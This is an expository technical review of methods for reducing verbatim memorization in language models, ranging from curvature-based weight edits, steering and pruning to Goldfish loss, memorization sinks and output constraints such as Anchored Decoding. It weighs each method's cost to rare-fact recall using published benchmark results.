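Developers have to apply differential privacy during training. After training, they can instead try to find and delete the parts of the model's weights that store memorized text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, by Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is a broad test of this idea. Their edit stopped a language model from reciting most of its memorized text, but also damaged fact recall and arithmetic. A narrower method did much less harm to fact recall, suggesting that at least part of that damage was avoidable.

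### Loss curvature

After training, researchers can shift a model's weights slightly and see how much its loss rises. This depends on the direction of the shift, meaning the particular combination of weights that they change. For a well-trained model, the rise is roughly

increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of the shift)²

Shifting the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in a sharp direction with a curvature of 100, but by only 0.005 in a comparatively flat direction with a curvature of 1.

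The loss on a single memorized passage curves very sharply as the weights change in some directions. The model predicts the passage almost perfectly, but this depends on precise weight values, so a small shift can ruin the prediction. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in diffusion models, a common type of image generator. Samples that copied training images had higher curvature than samples that did not.

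A direction that is sharper than another on one memorized passage can be flatter when curvature is averaged over many passages. Suppose one direction affects one memorized passage out of 10,000, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on the others. Its average curvature is 0.01. Another direction supports grammar and has a curvature of 1 on every passage, so its average is 1. The first direction is 100 times sharper on the memorized passage but 100 times flatter on average. Other memorized passages depend on other directions, so they don't add to the first direction's curvature the way every passage adds to that of a shared skill.

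Merullo and colleagues therefore expected that deleting the directions that are flattest on average would remove memorized text and leave general skills intact. But the same reasoning applies to rare facts. The warning about drugs A and B affects the loss on very few passages, so any direction that stores it will look flat too.

### How the edit works

The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. Calculating the curvature of every direction in a model this large is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC.

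They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. Each weight matrix in the model is a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. For each matrix, they recorded the numbers going in (the activations) and how sensitive the loss was to each number coming out (the gradients). They summarized the activations in one covariance matrix and the gradients in another, which show the directions in which each is typically large.

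The weight matrix has one component for each pair of an input direction and an output direction. K-FAC estimates a component's curvature by multiplying the strengths of its two directions. The edit ranks the components by this estimate, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has two output directions with strengths 4 and 1, and two input directions with strengths 3 and 1. Its four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first accounts for 60% of the total, so the edit sets the other three to zero.

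Merullo and colleagues edited only the feed-forward blocks in layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32 layers. These blocks process each token separately. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorized passages, but they used such passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

### What the edited model lost

To measure recitation, the researchers gave the model the first 64 tokens of memorized training passages and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on historical quotations, which they had not used to tune any of the methods. For these, the model had to supply only the last eight tokens.

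The table also includes BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that requires examples of the text to remove.

| Test on OLMo-2 7B | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| PopQA (fact recall) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
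| TriviaQA (fact recall) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA with a source supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |

The curvature edit preserved 95% to 106% of the model's original performance on logic and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74% to 86% on fact recall and 66% to 74% on mathematics. The edited model could still use facts it was given but often could no longer recall them from memory. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 13 points when the model had to rely on memory and by 4 points when it could read the answer in a supplied text.

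Accuracy seems to have fallen more on rarer facts. The researchers tested 26 types of factual relation. Accuracy on the rarest type, which links a company to its CEO, fell by 78% from its original level, while common types, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by a few points at most. But the ranking of the relations is only a proxy for frequency, and it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. CEOs also change, so the training text may contain conflicting answers, which could make these facts fragile regardless of how rare they are. And the test ranked types of relation, not individual facts, so it doesn't establish what happened to facts that appear only once.

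Much of the loss in mathematics came from calculation errors. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model got 260, but the edited model got 220. On a harder exam, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%.

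Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized the answers to small sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms it seldom uses for anything else. If the second is correct, the edit removed a general skill because the model rarely used it.

### Why an image classifier improved

The same edit made an image classifier more accurate. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels. Before the edit, the network gave 81.6% of these images their memorized label and only 10.5% their true one. Editing the first and last layers changed these figures to 3.5% and 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. (The paper elsewhere gives the accuracy before the edit as 68.7%, which would reduce the gain from 4.7 points to 3.)

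The edit improved the network's accuracy because the labels it had memorized were wrong. A network that has memorized one picture of a crab as "lobster" may make the same mistake on similar crabs. Removing that memory lets the features learned from correctly labeled crabs determine the answer. The edited network was still less accurate than one trained on clean labels, which reached 77.2%.

The language model, in contrast, had memorized many true facts. The image classifier may also have lost some useful memories. The researchers didn't report its accuracy on rare images with correct labels, and the gain from removing thousands of memorized wrong labels could easily hide such a loss.

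Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea on networks small enough to calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 small photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so sharpest directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs but cut accuracy on the noise images from 100% to below 30%. In the last layer, the same method could not separate the two kinds of image.

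The result also depended on which images were used to calculate the curvature. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, editing the whole network worked well if the calculation used only correctly labeled images. If it included mislabeled ones, the sharpest directions served both memorized and general knowledge, and the edit no longer separated the two.

This suggests that a developer could protect rare facts by adding texts such as drug leaflets to the sample used to calculate curvature. The directions storing those facts should then look sharper and survive the edit, but neither study tested this. Bernstein and colleagues warn that deleting flat directions may remove weak but useful features.

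### Methods that target known passages

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) introduced BalancedSubnet and found that it worked best of 17 ways to reduce memorization, tested mostly on small models. A developer supplies passages to forget and some ordinary text. The method searches for individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on the passages but stays low on the ordinary text.

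In the comparison by Merullo and colleagues, BalancedSubnet suppressed the training passages almost as well as the curvature edit did, yet preserved 97% to 98% of the model's accuracy on PopQA and TriviaQA. Suppressing those passages therefore did not require much of the factual loss that the curvature edit caused. But BalancedSubnet left the model able to recite 60% of the quotations, so the two methods did not suppress memorization equally overall. It also often made the model produce nonsense, such as one word repeated, in place of a memorized passage. The researchers did not separately report its effect on rare facts.

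The method works better on some models than on others. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, applied it to two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. On the model with 2.8 billion parameters, it cut recitation from 52.9% to 5.9%, but perplexity rose from 21.8 to 31.5. On the model with 6.9 billion, recitation fell only from 89.3% to 86.7%.

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that targets one memorized passage at a time. Each neuron in a feed-forward block has an output vector, a list of numbers that raises the scores of some possible next tokens and lowers those of others. The method chooses a token in the passage and finds neurons that help predict it. It then changes their output vectors to lower that token's score, while changing the scores of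 all other tokens as little as possible. If the model no longer predicts the chosen token, it usually can't continue the passage.

The researchers tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce at least approximately, restoring the original weights after each one. With at most five changes to output vectors per passage, the model still produced 14.5% of the passages when it always chose the most likely token. The researchers recovered 24.5% when they made 21 attempts using various ways of choosing tokens. Allowing 20 changes lowered this to 2.1%.

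Hakimi and colleagues tested fact recall with questions based on the database Wikidata, and average accuracy hardly changed after a single edit. But they also tested other texts where the next token was one that an edit had targeted and the original model had predicted it correctly. The edited model got 19.3% of these predictions wrong with five changes per passage, and 53.3% wrong with 20. An edit aimed at a drug's name in a memorized passage could therefore stop the model from giving that name in an unrelated warning. The Wikidata questions would not reveal this, because few of them depend on any particular token.

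The damage also accumulated over repeated edits to the same model. Accuracy on the Wikidata questions was down 1.3 points after 50 edits and 15.3 points after 100. After 100 edits, perplexity had risen by between 1.5 and 108, depending on the order of the edits. REVS, an older method that makes many more but smaller changes, lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points but left 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7% for output vector editing. Hakimi and colleagues didn't test rare facts separately.

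### Steering and pruning

Developers can also suppress memorization without changing a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues' own method, gated steering, alters the model's activations while it generates text. To set it up, they compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the memorized text. If both models give a token a similar probability, the token is predictable from general knowledge of language. If the first model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, it may have memorized that token.

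In the paper's example, the training data contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models predict "is", but only the model that has memorized the sentence predicts the digits. From tokens like these digits, the method learns to recognize activation patterns that tend to accompany memorized text. During generation, it corrects the activations only when it detects one of these patterns strongly enough.

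The comparison picks out the digits because they are an arbitrary fact, and it would pick out the name of drug B in the leaflet for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring token may reflect legitimate learning.

On the larger Pythia model, gated steering reduced recitation from 89.3% to 7.0%, and perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2. The researchers did not test general fact recall. However, they did run a test with invented customer records, each containing an email address, a phone number and an account number. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 100 such records along with GSM8K problems, then asked it for the records and tested it on new problems. The table gives the results for strong steering:

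| Copies of each record | Full records extracted, before and after | GSM8K accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 0% | 59.7% → 34.0% |
| 3 | 77% → 1% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| 8 | 100% → 84% | 60.0% → 47.3% |

With one copy of each record, there was nothing to suppress, but steering still made the model much worse at mathematics. With eight copies, most of the records remained extractable after steering. A more cautious version corrects the activations only after detecting the pattern at two tokens in a row. With three copies of each record, this version kept GSM8K accuracy at 46.7%, but 35% of the records remained extractable.

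Strong steering suppressed the information in these records as well as their exact wording. With three copies of each record, the model gave the correct email address for about 86% of the people before steering and at most 5% afterward, even when the researchers reworded the request. This is a good result for private data, but steering might block a harmless rare fact in the same way. Mathematics performance also fell steeply, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect was specific to memorized facts.

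Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, instead switched off attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They searched for heads that GPT-2 XL didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text, and found 729 among its 1,200. Without those heads, the model recited 473 memorized passages from 32-token prompts, down from 5,540, and its perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2. Switching off 729 randomly chosen heads also reduced recitation, but raised perplexity to about 147.

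The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence that the model kept its rare knowledge, because the researchers chose the heads to suit the kind of text used to measure perplexity. They ran a similar experiment with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They did not test fact recall, and they say these two benchmarks may not reflect it.

### Shared machinery or a blunt tool

The losses from the curvature edit could mean that models recall facts with the same mechanisms they use to recite text. If so, any method that thoroughly removed recitation would also remove facts. Alternatively, the edit may delete too much. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, acknowledges that the method can be heavy-handed.

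Merullo and colleagues have some evidence that arithmetic and trivia share machinery with memorized text. At one layer of OLMo-2, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Responses to arithmetic and trivia questions were more like those to memorized text, and responses to logic problems were more like those to ordinary text. This pattern closely matched how much the edit harmed each task.

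But two mechanisms can both have low curvature without sharing any weights. Curvature averaged over ordinary text mostly measures how widely the model uses a direction, so the edit will delete a rarely used fact and a rarely used passage even if the model stores them separately. BalancedSubnet suppressed the training passages with little loss of facts, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate. However, it might have removed many more facts if it had suppressed the quotations as thoroughly as the curvature edit did.

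Suppressing recitation may not require measuring curvature. Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, which deletes the weakest components of a weight matrix without using any data to rank them. It reduced recitation to 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5, about the same as the curvature edit. They did not report its effect on fact recall. On a smaller OLMo-2 model and on the image classifier, the curvature edit worked better.

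To settle the question, researchers would have to compare fact recall at equal levels of suppression, with suppression measured on passages the methods had not targeted. Because OLMo-2's training data is public, they could also sort the facts by how often they appear in it. Goodfire also suggests training useful abilities back into the edited model. If fact recall returned and recitation did not, the two could be separated in practice. But Merullo and colleagues expect further training could also bring back some of the memorized text.

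*CrispEdit* (2026) describes a method that updates a model's knowledge by changing its weights in flat (low-curvature) directions, to preserve its existing abilities. If rare facts are stored in those directions, such updates could overwrite them without changing scores on general benchmarks.

The evidence so far suggests that the curvature edit is imprecise, at least for the facts in these benchmarks, many of which probably appear often in the training data. For facts that appear only once, a more precise edit may not be enough. A drug warning and useless boilerplate can each affect the loss on only one passage, so average curvature cannot distinguish them, just as Feldman's learner cannot distinguish useful singletons from outliers. A developer would need other information about what to keep or forget, or a way to store memorized text separately during training.

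## Training that skips tokens or isolates memorized text

To edit memorized text out of a finished model, a developer has to find where training stored it. Two methods avoid this search by changing the training. The Goldfish loss excludes some tokens from the training loss, so the model never learns every token of a long passage. Memorization sinks collect what is specific to each passage in neurons that the developer later removes. Both methods reduced recitation with little or no drop in general test scores, but none of those tests singled out rare facts, so the effect on rare facts can so far only be estimated by calculation.

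### How the Goldfish loss works

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, calculate the usual training score, the average negative log probability, over only some of the tokens:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, Gᵢ is 1 if that token counts toward the loss and 0 if training skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them. When it generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess usually leads it away from the original text.

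Training has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If it skipped a fresh random quarter of the tokens each time, the model would learn from one copy what it missed in another. Hans and colleagues therefore choose which tokens to skip with a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The input is the preceding tokens (13 in the recommended setting), and the output is between 0 and 1. Training skips the next token if the output is below 1/k, so with k = 4 it skips about one token in four.

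A passage of 50 tokens then has about 12 gaps. If the model has learned all the other tokens perfectly and guesses each missing one correctly half the time, it will reproduce the passage exactly about once in 5,000 tries. By chance, about one passage in 50 has six or fewer gaps, and the model would reproduce a passage with six gaps once in 64 tries.

Skipping tokens in training makes long passages much harder for a model to reproduce, but has less effect on short ones. In an example from Hans and colleagues, training skips one token in three, and the model predicts trained tokens with 99.9% probability and skipped ones with 95%. It would reproduce a 256-token passage 1% of the time, compared with 77% after ordinary training, and a 16-token passage 75% of the time, compared with 98%. Most facts take fewer than 16 tokens, so whether a model learns one depends mainly on whether training skips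 the token that matters.

### When the gap falls on the fact

In the leaflet for drug A, that token is the name of drug B. If the leaflet is the only text with the warning and the name is a single token, training with k = 4 has a one in four chance of skipping the name. More copies of the leaflet don't help, because training skips the same token in every copy. But if two other texts give the warning in different words, the chance of skipping the name in all three is one in 64.

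| Different wordings of the fact | Name skipped in all of them, k = 4 | Name skipped in all of them, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.0008% |

These figures are calculated rather than measured. They assume that the hash treats each wording independently, and they count a fact as safe if training includes the name at least once, which may not be enough for the model to learn it. Longer names are more likely to be affected. With k = 4, training skips at least one token of a three-token name 58% of the time, although the model may be able to finish the name from other texts once it has the beginning.

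The calculation implies that facts with several wordings are fairly safe, while facts with only one wording are lost at the full skipping rate, however important they are. In Feldman's Zipf example with ten labels, losing a random quarter of the singletons would raise the error by about 1.8 percentage points, and losing all of them would raise it by about 7. Skipping one token in 50 would raise it by about 0.14 points.

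The real loss could be smaller, because the model still receives the skipped name as input. If the leaflet then says the combination causes dangerous bleeding, the model can learn to predict "bleeding" from the names of the two drugs. It might correctly answer whether a patient on drug A may take drug B, even if it can't name drug B when asked which drug to avoid.

Variation in wording helps preserve facts, but it also weakens the suppression of copied text. Any change in the tokens that the hash uses can change which tokens training skips, so a passage that appears in several slightly different versions can leak in full. A shorter hash window makes this less likely, but it also makes training skip the same tokens in common phrases wherever they appear. Hans and colleagues point out that with a window of seven tokens, a model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and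 Power" with "Power", however often the name appears. A longer window makes such losses rarer, but it lets changes further back in the text affect which tokens are skipped.

### What the first experiments found

Hans and colleagues first tried to force a model to memorize by training Llama 2 7B on the same 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training and none with the Goldfish loss at k = 4.

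They also trained models with about 1 billion parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens, which included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With k = 3 or 4, the models' overlap with these passages was mostly similar to that of a model that had never trained on them. With k = 4, 81% of the first departures from the original text were exactly at a skipped token, so skipping tokens does seem to stop recitation. Even an attack that explored 30 candidate continuations at once mostly failed with k = 3, though it worked better when training skipped fewer tokens.

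The Goldfish models showed no systematic loss on general benchmarks. Adding the Wikipedia passages to the training data improved their scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, as much as it improved the ordinary model's. This is some evidence that the Goldfish models learned from the content of the passages, but each passage appeared 50 times.

The paper also used an automatic measure to compare the meaning of the generated text with that of the original articles. Text from the model with ordinary training scored 97% for similarity, compared with 75% for the Goldfish loss and 5% for a model that had not seen the articles. The model trained with the Goldfish loss therefore retained much of the content without the exact wording. But the measure doesn't check individual facts, so a text can score well and still get a date or a name wrong.

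The method requires more training text. A model with k = 4 had to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion, and only then matched the ordinary model's average loss on new text. A developer who has already used all the available text on a rare subject cannot make up for the skipped tokens by training on that text again.

The Goldfish loss does not hide which texts a model trained on. With k = 4, one attack identified 88.5% of the repeated passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. This is a privacy weakness, and the method has no guarantee like that of differential privacy, but it also avoids the limit that differential privacy places on recalling singletons.

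### Apertus

The largest test so far is Apertus, a family of open language models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 2025) used the Goldfish loss to train versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They skipped only 2% of tokens (k = 50), with a hash window of 50 tokens.

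At this rate, a 50-token passage has one gap on average, and about 36% of such passages have none. The method therefore relies on longer passages. To test it, the developers planted excerpts from public-domain books in the training data, each between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the models between 50 and 5,000 tokens of an excerpt and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original, using ROUGE-L. This metric measures how much of the original appears in the output in the same order, even if other words come in between. Unrelated texts also score above zero because they share common words.

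The overlap score was about 0.18 for excerpts the models had never been trained on, and it was hardly higher for excerpts they had been trained on 128 times. The developers noticed that the models often repeated the same text when they always chose the most likely token, which could have lowered the scores artificially. They reran the test with some randomness in how tokens were chosen. This made the text about as varied as the originals, and the overlap stayed at the same level.

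The gaps alone can't explain this result. If Apertus had memorized everything between them, it should often have reproduced dozens of tokens before the first gap. The longest unbroken match averaged only about 1% of the passage, or five to seven tokens, so the models had apparently memorized very little of these excerpts. Even with ordinary training, 128 copies spread over trillions of tokens may be too few for lasting memorization, but there is no ordinarily trained Apertus model for comparison. In the developers' matched comparisons of smaller Llama models trained on 83 billion tokens, the Goldfish loss clearly reduced recitation, although overlap rose slightly in the 8-billion-parameter model for the most repeated passages.

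The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 planted excerpts, 22 had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7, and all of them came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. These texts also appeared many times elsewhere in the training data, often with different line breaks. An extra line break changes the hash for the next 50 tokens, so the model learned tokens from the web versions that training had skipped in the planted version. These works are out of copyright, but song lyrics and popular novels, the texts most likely to lead to a lawsuit, also circulate in many slightly different versions.

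On tests of factual knowledge, the smaller Apertus model did slightly better on average than Llama 3.1 8B, while the larger one did clearly worse than Llama 3.1 70B. The average covers seven multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Average | MMLU (academic subjects) | INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 56.9% | 61.6% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | 63.4% | 48.8% |
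| OLMo 2 7B | 51.6% | 60.5% | 33.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 58.9% | 65.2% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.7% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 62.0% | 71.9% | 50.6% |

These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of the Goldfish loss, because the models differ in many other ways. Apertus's developers trained it on text in more than 1,800 languages and excluded websites that had opted out of AI training. They also suspect that the larger model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was too low.

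The matched Llama models come closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each pair differed only in whether training skipped 2% of the tokens. On the easier of two sets of school-science questions, skipping tokens changed accuracy by less than two points, with gains in some pairs and losses in others. But on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, all six models scored between 23.7% and 27.0%. Because these scores are so close to chance, the effect of the Goldfish loss on factual knowledge remains unknown.

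The effect on rare facts is probably small at Apertus's rate. If 5% of a benchmark's questions depended on facts with a single wording, and training skipped the key token in 2% of them, accuracy would fall by 0.1 points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. But the same low rate does little to protect private details. A ten-token phone number has no skipped token 82% of the time, and the loss function treats it the same way as a drug warning. Apertus's developers dealt with this separately by removing personal information from the data before training.

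They also adapted documents about 100 invented events from the FictionalQA dataset, left some out of the training data, and repeated the others 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Questions about these events could show how much the models know beyond the exact text. But each included document appears at least ten times, so these documents can't represent ones that appear only once.

### Memorization sinks

The Goldfish loss makes a model learn less from each passage. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) instead let the model learn the whole passage but try to control where it stores what it learns.

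Their reason is that ordinary training mixes memorized text with general skills. They trained a small model on simple stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times, and then tried to remove the repeated stories by switching off neurons. This damaged the model's general ability more than removing random strings of tokens did. They also proved that, in a simplified linear network, training tends to store a memorized example by altering features the network already uses for general purposes, even when it could store the example separately. This may be one reason edits made after training also damage other abilities.

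To isolate memorized text, Ghosal and colleagues let repeated texts change only a set of memorization neurons and all other texts change only the remaining, general neurons. This failed in two ways. The general neurons learned more slowly because they were not trained on the repeated texts. They also came to depend on the memorization neurons, so removing those made the model worse.

Memorization sinks let every text train the general neurons. In each of the model's feed-forward blocks, most neurons are general and always active, and the rest form a pool of sinks. Each text's identification number determines a fixed subset of the sinks, and only those sinks are active whenever the model trains on that text. After training, the developer switches off the entire pool.

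This works because training reinforces general knowledge more often than memorized wording. Many texts reinforce the rules of grammar, so the general neurons retain them. Only copies of a passage reinforce its exact wording, and training on other texts partly overwrites it between copies. The sinks assigned to the passage are active less often than the general neurons, so other texts interfere with them less, and the wording gradually comes to be stored there. Because different texts activate different sinks, the general neurons can't become dependent on any particular ones.

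In the experiment with simple stories, 30% of the neurons in these blocks were sinks. Switching them off raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorized them. The model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with a small, repeated set of stories. Ordinary training made the loss on those stories much lower than the loss on new ones. Memorization sinks closed at least half of this gap, and the resulting models predicted new stories at least as well as a model that saw each story only once. However, a substantial part of the memorization remained, and both the models and the datasets were tiny by current standards.

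The method also depends on giving copies of a document the same identification number. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong number, but much less well when 50% did. In the larger experiments, the number was a hash of the document's tokens, so two versions of a text that differ by one word would normally activate different sinks.

The paper measures only how well models predict text, so the effect on facts is unknown. Rare facts may be lost, because the mechanism separates what many texts share from what is specific to one text, and an arbitrary fact found in a single leaflet is as specific as the leaflet's wording. If the leaflet's sinks absorb the warning, switching them off removes it. The Goldfish loss with k = 4 would still include the name of drug B in the training score three times out of four. A fact that appears in several different documents should be more likely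 to survive, since each document activates different sinks but they all train the general neurons.

A developer who knows which texts matter could limit the damage with either method. Hans and colleagues suggest applying the Goldfish loss only to high-risk sources, such as copyrighted books. A developer could similarly leave the sinks inactive while training on drug leaflets.

### Whether models can know what they can't recite

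Both methods assume that a model can lose the wording of a text and keep its content. The evidence supports this for content that appears in many forms, but it is much weaker for a fact with only one wording.

In FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models memorized fact sheets about invented events without gaining much usable knowledge. Models trained on varied documents about the events, however, improved on questions about them within the first 500 training steps, well before the strongest models could recite all the documents' endings. Invented documents made up 5% of the training text in these runs. When the researchers raised the share to 50% or 100%, the models seemed to memorize the documents word for word without any period of more general learning. The result at 5% favors methods that stop recitation early, but the models had several documents about each event to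 learn from.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, shows that rote memory can later become usable knowledge. The researchers first made language models memorize pairs of names linked by a meaningless token. They then trained the models briefly on a few meaningful prompts, after which the models could use the memorized pairs to answer in ordinary language. Suppressing a fact sheet that a model can only recite could therefore remove facts that further training would have made usable.

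Changing the training objective can also alter recitation without affecting general ability. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared two models with 3 billion parameters, one trained to predict text from left to right and one that often had to fill in a missing middle part from the text on both sides. The researchers tested about 337,000 short spans from repeated book excerpts. By a strict standard, they could extract 3,279 spans from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in model, although the two had nearly identical scores on eight benchmarks. But for excerpts repeated 128 times, the researchers could extract slightly more from the fill-in model. Each copy had its missing part in a different place, so repetition eventually exposed the whole text, as it would with a random Goldfish mask. The study did not test rare facts.

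Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, approached the question from the other side by increasing memorization. Their training score is a mixture:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss multiplies the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens by ten and heavily penalizes the model for scoring another token above the correct one. At α = 0 training is ordinary, and a higher α increases the pressure to memorize. For each of five benchmarks, Zhang and Emami put 50 questions and their answers into the training data and kept 950 out.

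Accuracy on the questions in the training data rose with α for all six models on all five benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, it was about 21 points higher at α = 1 than at α = 0 for the largest model and about 10 points higher for the smallest. Accuracy on the other questions stayed roughly the same.

The experiment doesn't show that memorization is useless for new questions, because the held-out questions were about other things and Feldman's theory predicts a benefit only for cases similar to the memorized ones. Questions about the memorized facts in new words would be a more relevant test. The experiment also starts from ordinary training and only adds pressure to memorize, so it can't show what a model loses when memorization falls below the usual level.

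In its experiments, models with ordinary training were worse at predicting the endings of rare sequences than of frequent ones, by about 4.4 points of loss. At α = 0.8 they predicted both better, and the difference fell to 2.5 points. Zhang and Emami emphasize that frequent sequences remain easier to memorize, but by these figures the rare ones gained more from the extra pressure to memorize. If the reverse also holds, reducing memorization would harm the prediction of rare text the most.

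## Blocking copied text at the output

A developer can use an output constraint to stop a model from printing memorized text without changing what the model stores. In tests on Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate of these constraints removed most of the copying with no measurable loss of factual accuracy on average. But it did this only with settings that provide no guarantee for a typical copied passage, and stricter settings probably reduce accuracy most on rare subjects.

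### Blocking exact matches

The simplest constraint stops a model from copying passages from a list of protected texts. Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, introduced MemFree, which checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of n tokens that also occurs in the list, the model must choose another. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether a very large set contains an item, keeps the check fast. MemFree catches only exact matches, so it doesn't block near-copies.

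This kind of blocking should do little harm to a model's ability to state rare facts. With n = 10, a model could not print ten tokens in a row from the leaflet for drug A, but it could still warn against drug B in its own words. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, tested a blocklist of this type on 850 ordinary prompts, and it never blocked anything. For works on the list, the share of words that a memorizing model reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches fell from 42% to 2%. The blocklist does not protect unlisted works.

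### Staying close to a safe model

Near access-freeness, a criterion that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023, requires a system's output to stay statistically close to that of a second, "safe" model that never had access to the protected text. The safe model would almost never write a long protected passage by chance, so the system should rarely write one either. The criterion doesn't require a list of text to block.

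Formally, a system p meets the criterion with a budget of K if, for every prompt x,

D(p(y | x) ‖ p_safe(y | x)) ≤ K

Here y is the response, and D is a measure of how far the system's probabilities are from the safe model's. The usual choice is the KL divergence, which for a single token is

KL = Σ p(token) × ln(p(token) / p_safe(token))

Suppose the safe model gives the name of drug B a probability of 0.1%, and the system raises it to 90% while scaling down the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor. The system's KL divergence from the safe model is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.999), or about 5.9 nats. If the safe model had given the name a probability of 20%, the divergence would be about 1.1 nats.

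The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a system can keep the total within a set limit by limiting the divergence at each token.

### How Anchored Decoding works

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a practical system. The system combines a safe model with a "risky" one, which is more capable but may have memorized protected text. In the main experiment, the risky model was Llama 3.1 70B and the safe model was TinyComma 1.8B, which the researchers trained on about 170 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text.

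At each step, both models calculate probabilities for the next token. The method then looks for the probabilities that are as close as possible to the risky model's without exceeding the token's budget. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

p(token) ∝ p_safe(token)^(1 − w) × p_risky(token)^w

The weight w is between 0 and 1. If the risky model's probabilities fit within the budget, w is 1 and the method uses them unchanged. If the budget is zero, w is 0 and the method uses only the safe model's probabilities. Otherwise, the method searches for the value of w that uses exactly the full budget.

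Suppose again that the safe model gives the name of drug B a probability of 0.1% and the risky model gives it 90%. With equal weights, the name gets a probability of about 9%, and the combined model diverges from the safe one by 0.3 nats. If the limit on divergence is one nat, the risky model's weight w can rise to about 0.62, which raises the probability to about 22%.

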